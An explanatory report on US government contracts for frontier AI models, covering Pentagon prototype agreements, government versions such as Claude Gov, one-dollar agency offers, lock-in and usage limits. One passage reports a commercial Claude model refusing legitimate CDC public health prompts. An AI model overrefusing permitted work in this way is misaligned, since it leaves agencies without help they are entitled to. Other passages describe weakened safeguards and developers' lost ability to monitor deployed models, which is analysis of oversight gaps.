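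An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the contract would explore how the company's tools could "improve military operations". The spokesperson said the applications were still undecided and might involve any of OpenAI's services. All uses had to comply with OpenAI's policies, including the ban on developing or using weapons.

That restriction ruled out at least weapons development and testing from the cell's warfighting list, and perhaps some of the work on autonomous systems. It did not clearly rule out planning, logistics, intelligence or command and control. OpenAI's examples were a poor guide to the limits of the agreement. So was the official's remark about lethality, since a workflow that gets spare parts to a squadron sooner could count as improving lethality. The two accounts were probably meant for different audiences. OpenAI had employees and customers who were uneasy about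 military work, while the CDAO had to show a new administration that it was useful to fighting forces.

The other companies' descriptions suggest that "agentic workflows" did not mean the same thing to each of them:

- Anthropic said it would work with the department to find promising uses, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that it would train its models further on the department's own material. It also planned to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to exchange performance data and feedback from operations.
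- Google's announcement was closer to a catalogue. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, wrote that the department "may deploy" the company's AI chips, its data centres across the contiguous United States, and Agentspace, a product for running AI agents inside an organisation.
- xAI used its award to launch Grok for Government, a line of products for public agencies, just as OpenAI had launched OpenAI for Government in June.

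An agreement like Anthropic's could affect a developer more deeply than one like Google's. A company that trains models on military data and receives reports from operations learns what the Defense Department values and can build later models accordingly, while a company that mainly rents out chips and data centres has less reason to change its models. The CDAO (2025) presented this learning as a benefit, saying the awards would "increase the ability of these companies to understand and address critical national security needs".

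The four companies received identical sums, down to the dollar, despite having very different plans. The CDAO probably set a standard entry payment and left the projects for later, because the amounts would almost certainly have differed if it had defined and priced each project first. This explanation also fits the OpenAI spokesperson's remark that the applications were undecided.

### What came of the agreements

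Little is publicly known about what the four companies delivered under these agreements. The military used their models, but much of that use did not result from these agreements.

Claude is the clearest case of substantial use. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the department and other national security agencies used it until the end of February 2026 for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Several of these uses appear on the cell's warfighting list. The July agreement may have extended this work but did not start it, since Claude had been available on classified networks through Palantir since late 2024 and the department had begun using Claude Gov four months before the award.

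In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work, beginning with Google's Gemini. The site was the most visible product of the department's push to adopt such models, and it resembled the "general-use platforms" in the CDAO's call for pitches more than the agentic workflows in its July announcement. It is unclear how much of the site, if any, the four agreements paid for. The number of people who have logged in would not measure what the agreements achieved, because it includes people who ask a chatbot to shorten a memo but never use a custom-built prototype.

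Other parts of the military bought from the same developers separately. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". Cyber Command obligated the full $3.5 million at once, nearly twice the recorded obligation under OpenAI's CDAO agreement. The deal attracted far less attention because it lacked the $200 million ceiling of the CDAO agreement.

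The largest expansion came in 2026, when the department made deals to use commercial models on classified networks. It reached agreements with OpenAI and xAI around the beginning of March, and later with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. A CDAO prototype was not a necessary step, since Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia obtained similar deals without having been among the four companies with 2025 agreements. For OpenAI, xAI and Google, the deals might look like the production stage that the 2025 agreements were meant to lead to. It is not publicly known whether the department used its power to skip a competition for any of them.

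### Speed and choice against competition and disclosure

One argument for this kind of agreement is speed. OpenAI had its agreement 46 days after the CDAO began taking pitches, and the other three were public 28 days later. Large defense software contracts can take a year or more to award, and by then the models a company offered in its bid may be out of date. The CDAO said in July that the awards showed defense buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology". A former Pentagon contracting official cited by Senator Warren's office (2025) said some companies had been under consideration for months, so the true interval was probably longer than 46 days. The interval also covers only the time to signing, and nine months after OpenAI's agreement the department had committed almost nothing more.

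Because the commitments were small, the department gained working relationships with four leading developers for about $8 million, and could drop at little cost any whose models proved unsuitable. Congress encouraged agreements of this kind in 2017, when it told the department to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototyping programmes where the defense secretary found them appropriate.

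Having several suppliers should also protect the department if one fails or refuses its terms. Events in February 2026 offer some support for this. Fortune reported that OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models on the day the department broke with Anthropic. But OpenAI and xAI needed new deals before the department could use their models on classified networks, where Claude had been running for more than a year. Eight months after the awards, the department still could not swap one developer for another wherever it needed to.

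Under this arrangement, each developer has three approved rivals and therefore less power to insist on its own conditions, particularly if the department may soon choose one of those rivals for production.

The first objection concerns competition. Federal records list all four agreements as competed under "full and open" procedures, but give the number of bidders as "not applicable". No public information shows who else applied, or whether or how the CDAO compared the applicants. The same former official said xAI's award "came out of nowhere". That complaint gained attention because the company's Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic posts days before the announcement. One unnamed official's recollection is weak evidence of favouritism, but with an ordinary contract, a losing bidder could have challenged the choice and forced the department to defend it.

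At $2 million per company, a loose selection does limited harm. It can do more at the production stage, because the first selection legally counts as the competition for everything that follows. If the CDAO did choose the four companies through its marketplace, a five-minute video could be the only competitive step before a production contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The prototype would then have to substitute for a competition by showing that the product is good, but the department decides whether the prototype succeeded and does not have to publish the results or test rival products on the same task.

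Disclosure is the weaker point. The department has not published the text of these four agreements, although it could sign an agreement in six weeks and still publish the text afterwards with sensitive parts removed. Congress once required a yearly report on the department's prototype agreements, covering who took part, what they were paid and how the projects turned out, but the requirement in the U.S. Code (2023) expired at the end of 2023. If it had continued, the report for fiscal year 2025 would have covered all four awards.

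Even members of Congress have had trouble seeing the terms. In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the department for a copy of its later agreement with xAI and its communications with the company about it, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). When the department uses the prototype route to award a production contract above $100 million, the law requires it to notify her committee, among others, and to send the committee its written reasons, but not the contract.

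## Government versions of the models

By the time the CDAO signed its agreements in summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI already offered products with "Gov" in their names. The label can refer to a separate model trained for government users or to a commercial model running on servers that meet government security rules. Anthropic's Claude Gov is a separate model, while ChatGPT Gov began as the commercial model, hosted differently. It is harder to tell which description fits Google's Gemini for Government and xAI's Grok for Government.

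### Where a government version can differ

A commercial model declines some requests because its developer trained it to. This behaviour is in the weights, so it remains when the model runs on networks the developer can't reach, and changing it usually takes more training. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He blamed Anthropic's "constitution", a set of rules emphasising ethics and safety, and said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour. If he was right, deleting the whole usage policy would not have resolved his objection. The two courts hearing Anthropic's cases later disagreed about what such built-in restrictions imply.

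Monitoring software runs alongside the model and checks for signs of harmful activity. A developer can adjust this software without retraining the model, but only if the developer or a cooperative host operates it.

A usage policy can cover misuse that neither the model nor the monitoring software can detect. For example, a prompt asking a model to summarise a batch of phone records can look the same whether the user is investigating one suspect or watching a whole city.

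Hosting determines who can read the prompts, switch the model off or replace it. If a developer moves its commercial model to a government cloud without changing anything else, the model will refuse the same requests as before, but the developer may no longer be able to see what customers are doing.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic adapted Claude for classified work in two steps, according to a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. Employees with security clearances first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, for the classified environment. Anthropic later developed Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense. The Defense Department had been using Claude Gov for about three months before Anthropic announced it in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). That page is dated 6 June, but SiliconANGLE's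 *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported the launch a day earlier. Anthropic built Claude Gov before it had a CDAO agreement, so money from that agreement can't have been the original reason for building it, though the hope of such contracts may have been.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Caution makes sense in a public model when a user pastes in what looks like a leaked secret, but an analyst with a clearance may work with such material all day. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, also describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic also announced that the models better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that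 matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. Ramasamy credited "real-world feedback" from customers in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

Neither the announcement nor the complaint specifies how much less often the model refuses requests, or which ones it still refuses. The complaint says only that Anthropic did not train or test Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. This does not mean that Anthropic trained it to refuse such work, and a model not trained for a task may still attempt it and do it badly.

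According to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the commercial model's automatic safeguards. The software assigns and records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block a request or change how the model behaves. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the court did not say who can or whether anyone reviews them.

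Anthropic's exceptions for government customers are in an addendum to its ordinary usage policy, according to the complaint. The department and Anthropic later came into conflict over the two main remaining limits, which the company could enforce only through the contract.

Once Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed model doesn't learn from use or change by itself, and Anthropic can't send it updates. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud provider test before it replaces the old one. Anthropic made the same points to the federal appeals court in Washington, where it said it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

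This account comes largely from sworn declarations by Anthropic's own employees, which helped the company's case. The facts are "undisputed" in the legal sense that the government offered no evidence against them, and the court did not check them independently. But the government's failure to contest them lends them considerable support. The department had initially justified excluding Anthropic partly by warning that the company could disable Claude during an operation. It had access to the systems and a strong incentive to show how this could happen, yet it dropped the claim.

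It is less clear how the military used the model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself. She described it as sitting "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. But Anthropic's complaint lists, among Claude's defense applications, autonomously completing complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations. Kahn may have been describing typical use while Anthropic described the most advanced, but Anthropic does not say in the complaint how common such projects were.

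Some of the best evidence of Claude's quality comes from officials who were in a dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 an unnamed official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Neither remark shows that the special training was responsible, and Claude's advantage may have come from more than a year on classified networks, during which staff built their work around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but any replacement still had to pass security reviews. Kahn said even Microsoft Office could take months to install.

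### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using a general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not say what the prompts were about. A plausible explanation is that the CDC studies dangerous pathogens, and its staff's questions might sound like an attempt to make a weapon if they came from a stranger.

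Ramasamy said that once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's "mission and expertise". Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved" in emails that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged with Michael between December 2025 and March 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic gave the CDC a different model or loosened the safeguards on the one it had.

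The government repeatedly cited the episode in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the company had added the restrictions maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The simplest reading is that the CDC had a product meant for the general public. Secure hosting alone would not have solved the CDC's problem, which was what the model would answer.

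Commercial models were common in civilian agencies. The court described the August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration as covering Claude Gov for all three branches of government, but Anthropic had said two months earlier that access to those models was limited to users in classified environments. NOTUS reported that staff at the Food and Drug Administration were using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. One employee said it had "no substitute" for serious scientific work. The Department of Veterans Affairs called its product "Claude for Government". Despite the similar names, not every agency had the less restricted Claude Gov models.

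### ChatGPT Gov, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. An agency could run it in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which let the agency keep control of its data and security settings. ChatGPT Gov used GPT-4o, which OpenAI also offered to the public. The difference was therefore in hosting, which would not by itself have made the model refuse fewer requests.

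In June 2025 OpenAI brought its public sector work together as OpenAI for Government. It offered agencies ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Enterprise (its product for large organisations) and "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether "custom" meant fewer refusals, training on government data or something else. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claimed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to provide custom models to national security customers. Claude Gov was in use by March 2025, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI may have offered custom models before announcing them.

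OpenAI said that its February 2026 deal for classified networks kept the same core limits that Anthropic fought for, according to TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*. OpenAI and the department also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published and the California court quoted. His opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. The disagreement does raise the question of whether OpenAI can see or stop anything on those networks when Anthropic could not, which the contract's list of forbidden uses can't settle.

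Google launched Gemini for Government in August 2025 through an agreement with the General Services Administration. The package combined Gemini models with tools for searching an agency's documents and running AI agents. In December it became the first product on GenAI.mil, which meets Impact Level 5. The package looks more like commercial software in approved hosting than a separately trained model, but its name and list of tools don't show whether Google changed what the model refuses to do.

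xAI's offer was mostly a plan when the company announced it on 14 July 2025. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that xAI would start to build custom models for national security and "critical science", make them available in classified and other restricted environments, and provide engineers with security clearances. The General Services Administration had also put xAI's products on its purchasing schedule, so agencies could buy the existing Grok before any custom version appeared.

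Built In reported that by early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift guardrails for government users in unclassified settings. "Guardrails" could mean the usage policy, the monitoring or the training. If the companies changed only the policy, their models would still refuse the same requests, but users would no longer break a contract by making them. The report is therefore too vague to show that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok had become a different model for military staff in the way that Claude Gov was.

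| Product | Launch | Hosting | Authorization level | Known changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | In use from March 2025, public in June | Classified networks, through partners | Impact Level 6 for Palantir's platform | Separately trained; fewer refusals, according to Anthropic |
| Claude for civilian agencies | Government-wide agreement in August 2025 | Partners' cloud services | FedRAMP High for Claude | None known; some agencies used a commercial model |
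| ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | The agency's own Azure cloud | Depends on that cloud | None at launch |
| OpenAI's custom models | On offer by June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Custom, with no details in the announcement |
| Gemini for Government | August 2025 | Google's cloud; GenAI.mil from December 2025 | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil | Unclear |
| Grok for Government | July 2025 | Classified and restricted environments planned | None reported at launch | Custom models planned |

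### What the developer can no longer see

An arrangement like Claude Gov's gives the Defense Department privacy and a model that will answer more of its questions and that the supplier can't withdraw during a dispute. The department's prompts may reveal what the military knows, whom it is watching or what it plans to do, and a live connection from a classified network to a company's ordinary servers would be a security hole. Any supplier would have trouble seeing how its model is used on such a network, so Anthropic did not give up that visibility only to please a customer.

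Anthropic loses the ability to detect misuse. If someone used Claude Gov to monitor Americans in bulk, the software might record a high risk score for every prompt, and the company would still not know, though it could find out from a partner, a whistleblower or the press. The department has its own lawyers and inspectors, who are better placed than a vendor to judge whether an intelligence operation is lawful. That reasonably answers the concern if they check how staff use the model, but there is no public evidence that anyone reviews the scores for this purpose.

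Errors are also harder to notice than refusals. The CDC's staff could tell when the model refused a request, but an analyst who receives a fluent but wrong summary of a foreign document may never notice the error, and so never report it. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't cover mistakes that users missed or chose not to share.

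Users who do spot mistakes learn to work around them. Kahn expected the switch away from Claude to raise the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, because staff would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the new model made different ones. Much of what the military knew about Claude's weaknesses was therefore in its users' habits. The exchange of performance data planned under Anthropic's CDAO agreement could have captured some of this knowledge, but the department would still have decided what to share.

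A known fault takes longer to fix on a classified network, where the faulty version stays in use until the developer has trained a replacement and the department has approved it. A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter or replace the model when it discovers a problem. The delay does give the department time to make sure that the new version works.

### Safety testing

Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but gave no results in the announcement. The company publishes system cards, long reports on how its commercial models perform in safety tests. These are useful evidence when an agency uses the commercial version, but less useful for Claude Gov, because Anthropic deliberately changed when the model refuses requests, and training that changes one behaviour can affect others. A commercial model's score on refusing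 harmful requests is probably among the results least likely to apply to Claude Gov.

The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the most detailed public description of government testing. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the cloud provider and the Defense Department test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, including the department's intended uses, and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The ruling includes no scores or pass marks.

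Tests of this kind can show whether a model is useful for planning or analysis. They can show how it responds to unlawful requests only if the department includes such requests in its scenarios. The government cast doubt on how much testing can reveal when it argued in court that AI models are so opaque that a supplier could hide a vulnerability in a new version. However, it offered no evidence that its own tests would miss one.

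Anthropic's complaint mentions one earlier exercise, in which the company evaluated a model with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment in 2024. The exercise took place before the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, so it can't substitute for a test of the version the military used.

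## One-dollar offers to federal agencies

Civilian agencies mostly used the developers' commercial models, and from August 2025 they could order them for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated these prices through OneGov, a programme it started in April 2025 so that the government could buy common technology as a single customer. For decades agencies had negotiated separately for the same software and often paid different prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. OneGov covers much more than AI, and in about nine months the GSA made nearly two dozen deals with companies including Microsoft and Uber.

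### How an agency places an order

The GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of products that suppliers offer on terms the GSA has already negotiated. The GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to it on 5 August 2025. A OneGov offer is a special price on a catalogue item. One reseller's executive told FedScoop that it was "like any other line item". Agencies usually order through Carahsoft, a large software reseller, and then work with the developer on installation and support.

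Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* describes a July 2026 order in which the Federal Communications Commission paid Carahsoft $1 for an 85-day trial of Claude.

Mike Horton, who was the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, doubted that one agreement could suit every agency. He wanted a contract that set out his department's needs, and he worried that having GSA officials in between would make it harder to hold a supplier to its terms. The GSA and OpenAI's head of government sales both replied that agencies deal directly with the companies. That addresses technical support better than enforcement, because an agency that has paid only a dollar can put little pressure on a supplier by withholding payment.

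### The offers of 2025

The GSA (2025) announced the first offer, from OpenAI, on 6 August and encouraged other American AI companies to follow. Six days later it announced Anthropic's offer, which also covered Congress and the courts if they approved it. Google undercut both companies at 47 cents, in an agreement announced on 21 August. In September xAI offered 42 cents, and the GSA advertised that agreement as having its lowest price and longest term so far. Perplexity, whose search product can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, followed in November under an agreement with the GSA.

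| Company | Announced | Price | Length | Product | Who could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise | Executive branch |
| Anthropic | 12 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | All three branches |
| Google | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026, as first announced | Gemini for Government | Federal agencies |
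| xAI | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | 19 November 2025 | $0.25 per agency | To March 2027 | Enterprise Pro for Government | Federal agencies |

OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) limits the offer to the executive branch, while the GSA's announcement referred to every participating federal agency. By autumn 2026 several news outlets were describing Anthropic's offer as $1 per user, but the GSA had announced it as $1 per agency, and the telecoms regulator's whole order came to $1.

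Carahsoft told buyers that OpenAI's offer would end on 30 September 2026 regardless of when they joined, so an agency that ordered in June 2026 got less than four months. The one-dollar price covered only the basic product. Agencies had unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for 60 days, after which they could buy packs of credits, and they could pay extra for training and support. xAI presented subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels as an upgrade from its 42-cent offer.

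By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. That figure includes staff who never open the tools. In September the GSA claimed that the AI deals had saved about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million employees, which works out to about $400 per employee. The GSA did not explain in that announcement how it calculated the savings. If it compared the offers with normal prices for everyone who had access, most of the claimed saving is money that agencies would never have spent.

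### What replaced them in 2026

Three of the offers were due to end on 30 September 2026, and the companies handled this differently. OpenAI switched to charging by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the new terms, which run for 27 months from 1 October 2026. Agencies get half off the price of tokens, with no minimum order, and don't pay the licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. OpenAI also opened the deal to state, local and tribal governments, which brought the eligible workforce to about 23 million people.

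The GSA ended Anthropic's first agreement during the dispute of February 2026 and later revived it. The agreement was extended by one month, to 31 October. Anthropic then began charging for tokens as well, at a 40% discount, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

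As of late November 2026, GSA's price list, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI), listed Anthropic's discount as running until January 2029. The xAI and Perplexity offers still had their original prices. Two of the four frontier developers had ended their nominal prices.

### A worked example

Before the offer, the government's contracted price for ChatGPT was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* of August 2025. An agency giving ChatGPT to 10,000 staff would owe $1.91 million a year at that price. Under the offer it would pay $1, so OpenAI would nominally forgo $1,909,999.

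The real loss of revenue is probably smaller, because an agency new to the technology might have bought only 1,000 seats, for $191,000. But OpenAI also has to pay for the computing that all 10,000 people use, and it has not made that cost public.

If OpenAI had returned to the old seat price on renewal, the agency's bill would have risen from $1 to $1.91 million. Under the terms OpenAI offered, the agency does not pay the licence fee of $1.8 million a year (10,000 users at $15 a month), and its bill depends on use. The levels of use below are assumptions.

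| Average use per person per month, at full price | Yearly bill for 10,000 people after the 50% discount |
|---|---|
| $5 | $300,000 |
| $10 | $600,000 |
| $32 | $1.92 million, about the same as the old seat price |
| $100 | $6 million |

An agency that budgets from average use per employee can miss most of the risk. Suppose 500 employees run software agents that each use $1,000 worth of tokens a month, while the other 9,500 employees use $5 worth each. The agency pays about $3.3 million a year, and 5% of its staff account for more than nine-tenths of the bill. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned of this pattern in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Gartner, another research firm, added that suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens, which makes budgeting even harder.

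Google's standard Gemini package covers 1,000 users, and Google adds more at no charge during the offer, but Carahsoft told buyers that they would have to renew at a price per user. An agency that gave everyone a free account would then have to pay for all of them or cut some users off.

### Why sell below cost

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the offers create "behavioral" lock-in, where habit keeps an agency using a product even if it could technically switch. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that she said in August 2026 that most people stick with the tool they have because moving is "such a pain", and that she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account, because her projects were in it.

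An agency's data and custom tools add to the cost of leaving an AI product. Staff can build their own AI agents in Gemini for Government, and Perplexity's product can connect to an agency's shared files and email. The files are easy to move, but someone has to rebuild and retest the connections, saved instructions and agents that staff have set up.

Security approval also favours early entrants. Once a product has passed its FedRAMP review, adding another agency costs the developer little. Each agency's own officials must still approve the product, and sources told FedScoop in August 2025 that the low prices seemed partly designed to speed up that approval. A later rival has to persuade the same officials to repeat the process for a similar tool.

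Federal users are also good advertising. When OpenAI opened its discount to state and local governments, it reported that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could produce most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes instead of days or months. OpenAI chose the example and did not say how accurate the reviews were, but a state health department may still find it persuasive. PYMNTS also cited practical feedback and political goodwill as benefits to the companies at a time when federal policymakers were debating how to regulate them. Once OpenAI was charging a dollar, a competitor charging $191 a seat would have attracted few agencies.

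A large agency can become a valuable customer after an initial discount. The Transportation Department chose Google Workspace, an email and document suite, under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Google and Carahsoft executives said that savings from an earlier OneGov discount had made the contract possible. The department has more than 50,000 staff to move, so the contract comes to roughly $350 per person per year.

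A free software offer has led to large bills for federal agencies before. In 2021 Microsoft offered federal customers a free security upgrade, and many agencies began paying for it when the trial ended because replacing it would have been costly and disruptive. ProPublica, which investigated that offer, later presented it as a cautionary tale for the AI deals.

One risk of a very low price is "buying-in," which federal purchasing rules define as offering a price below expected cost in the hope of making up the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. The rules don't forbid low prices, but they require officials to stop the supplier from recovering its losses that way. Officials can, for example, fix later prices at the start. The GSA's 2025 announcements did not include renewal prices for any of the four developers.

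Ask Sage, whose software runs the Army's AI workspace, filed a formal protest against the deals. It argued that very low first-year prices with no stated price for later years could weaken competition, and that some of the products lacked required security authorizations, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Ask Sage had an obvious interest, since it sells agencies another way to reach the same kinds of models. But its concern about later prices has held up well. Agencies plan their budgets many months ahead, yet OpenAI's customers learned the new terms 20 days before the old ones ended, and Anthropic's had four days' notice. Google's second extension appeared two days after its offer had lapsed.

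### The government's defences

The White House budget office had told agencies to guard against lock-in before any of these offers existed. Its memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, calls for contract terms that let agencies take their data and models elsewhere, require suppliers to pass on the knowledge needed to run a system, and make licensing and prices clear. These terms address technical lock-in but do little to ease a switch for 10,000 people who have learned to work with one chatbot. The memorandum also applies only to purchases begun about six months or more after it was issued, so it did not cover the first OneGov orders. The GSA cited it in its announcements mainly as support for faster buying.

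Short terms are another possible defence. Carahsoft told buyers that OpenAI's first subscriptions would not renew automatically, so each agency had to decide again whether it wanted the product. But GSA officials said in September 2025, according to MeriTalk, that they were trying to lengthen the deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer, which here means the company that makes the software. A longer deal postpones the price rise but also gives staff more time to become dependent on the product.

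Having several suppliers is the strongest defence. An agency could order ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok together for less than $3 and compare them on its own work. In August 2025, the GSA also launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers. Staff who get used to USAi can switch models without learning a new program. USAi was free at first, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs.

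Switching suppliers still takes more than a change of settings. Carvao argues that, in tasks such as summarising documents and reviewing public comments, a new supplier may change what the system "notices, downplays, or misses". A careful agency would therefore have to check the new model's work from scratch, which is a reason to keep its current supplier even when a rival is cheaper.

Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, hoped that the trial period would lead to fairer prices. In December 2025 he told FedScoop that he expected suppliers to come back with figures on actual usage and the cost of providing it. A developer can also see from these figures which agencies rely on its product most.

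The renewals so far suggest that developers still had to compete for agencies' business, which held prices down. OpenAI dropped its licence fee and halved its usage price, Anthropic offered nearly as large a discount, and Google did not raise its price. But a percentage discount does not limit what agencies pay, because the developer sets the full price to which the discount applies. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs the GSA's office for IT products, has said that prices will "eventually increase".

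In October 2026, however, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), which cited Nextgov. This could be a sign of lock-in, but it could equally mean that staff had tried several models at almost no cost and preferred one, as the trial offers were meant to allow.

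### A condition on how the models behave

On 23 July 2025, two weeks before the first offers, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order restricts how a developer may shape a model's answers if it wants to sell to the government, whereas a usage policy binds the customer.

The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

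The budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a developer violates the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model. That charge could be many thousands of times the price of a product sold for a dollar. The guidance came after the first OneGov offers but before OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 agreements.

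Developers comply largely by providing documents. The guidance directs agencies to obtain the developer's usage policy, a technical description of the model such as a system card, user instructions, and a way for users to report answers that seem to break the principles. Developers already publish much of this for their commercial products. They do not normally have to reveal a model's weights.

Neutrality is much harder to establish than disclosure. People who disagree about a subject will often disagree about whether an answer is neutral, and the order's only named example of dogma comes from one side of American politics. An official could use the principle against an accurate answer that the administration disliked. A developer that sells the same model to everyone could respond by retraining it for all its customers, or more cheaply by giving the government version different standing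 instructions. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it mainly affects civilian sales.

The GSA also does some of its own testing. Before it accepted xAI's offer, its AI safety team tested Grok 4 and decided that the model met the agency's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. That was about two months after Grok's antisemitic posts.

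In March 2026 the GSA proposed a broader contract clause for AI. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft required AI systems used for GSA contracts to be American-made, kept government data under government ownership, and made the prime contractor responsible for the use of AI under the contract. When an agency buys through Carahsoft, the prime contractor is the reseller, which did not train the model and does not control how it answers.

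## Who decides which uses are allowed

In summer 2025 the developers still decided how the military could use their models. OpenAI said that every use under its CDAO agreement had to fit its usage policies. Anthropic's terms for defense customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Defense Department use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The department had excluded Anthropic, which refused to allow either of the two uses it had barred.

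Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit, and the department's lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law means. Suppose an officer wants a model to sort phone location records the department has bought. A usage policy might forbid the task even if it is legal. Under the clause, the officer needs only a department lawyer's approval, and the supplier may never learn that the question came up.

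### From one negotiation to a general rule

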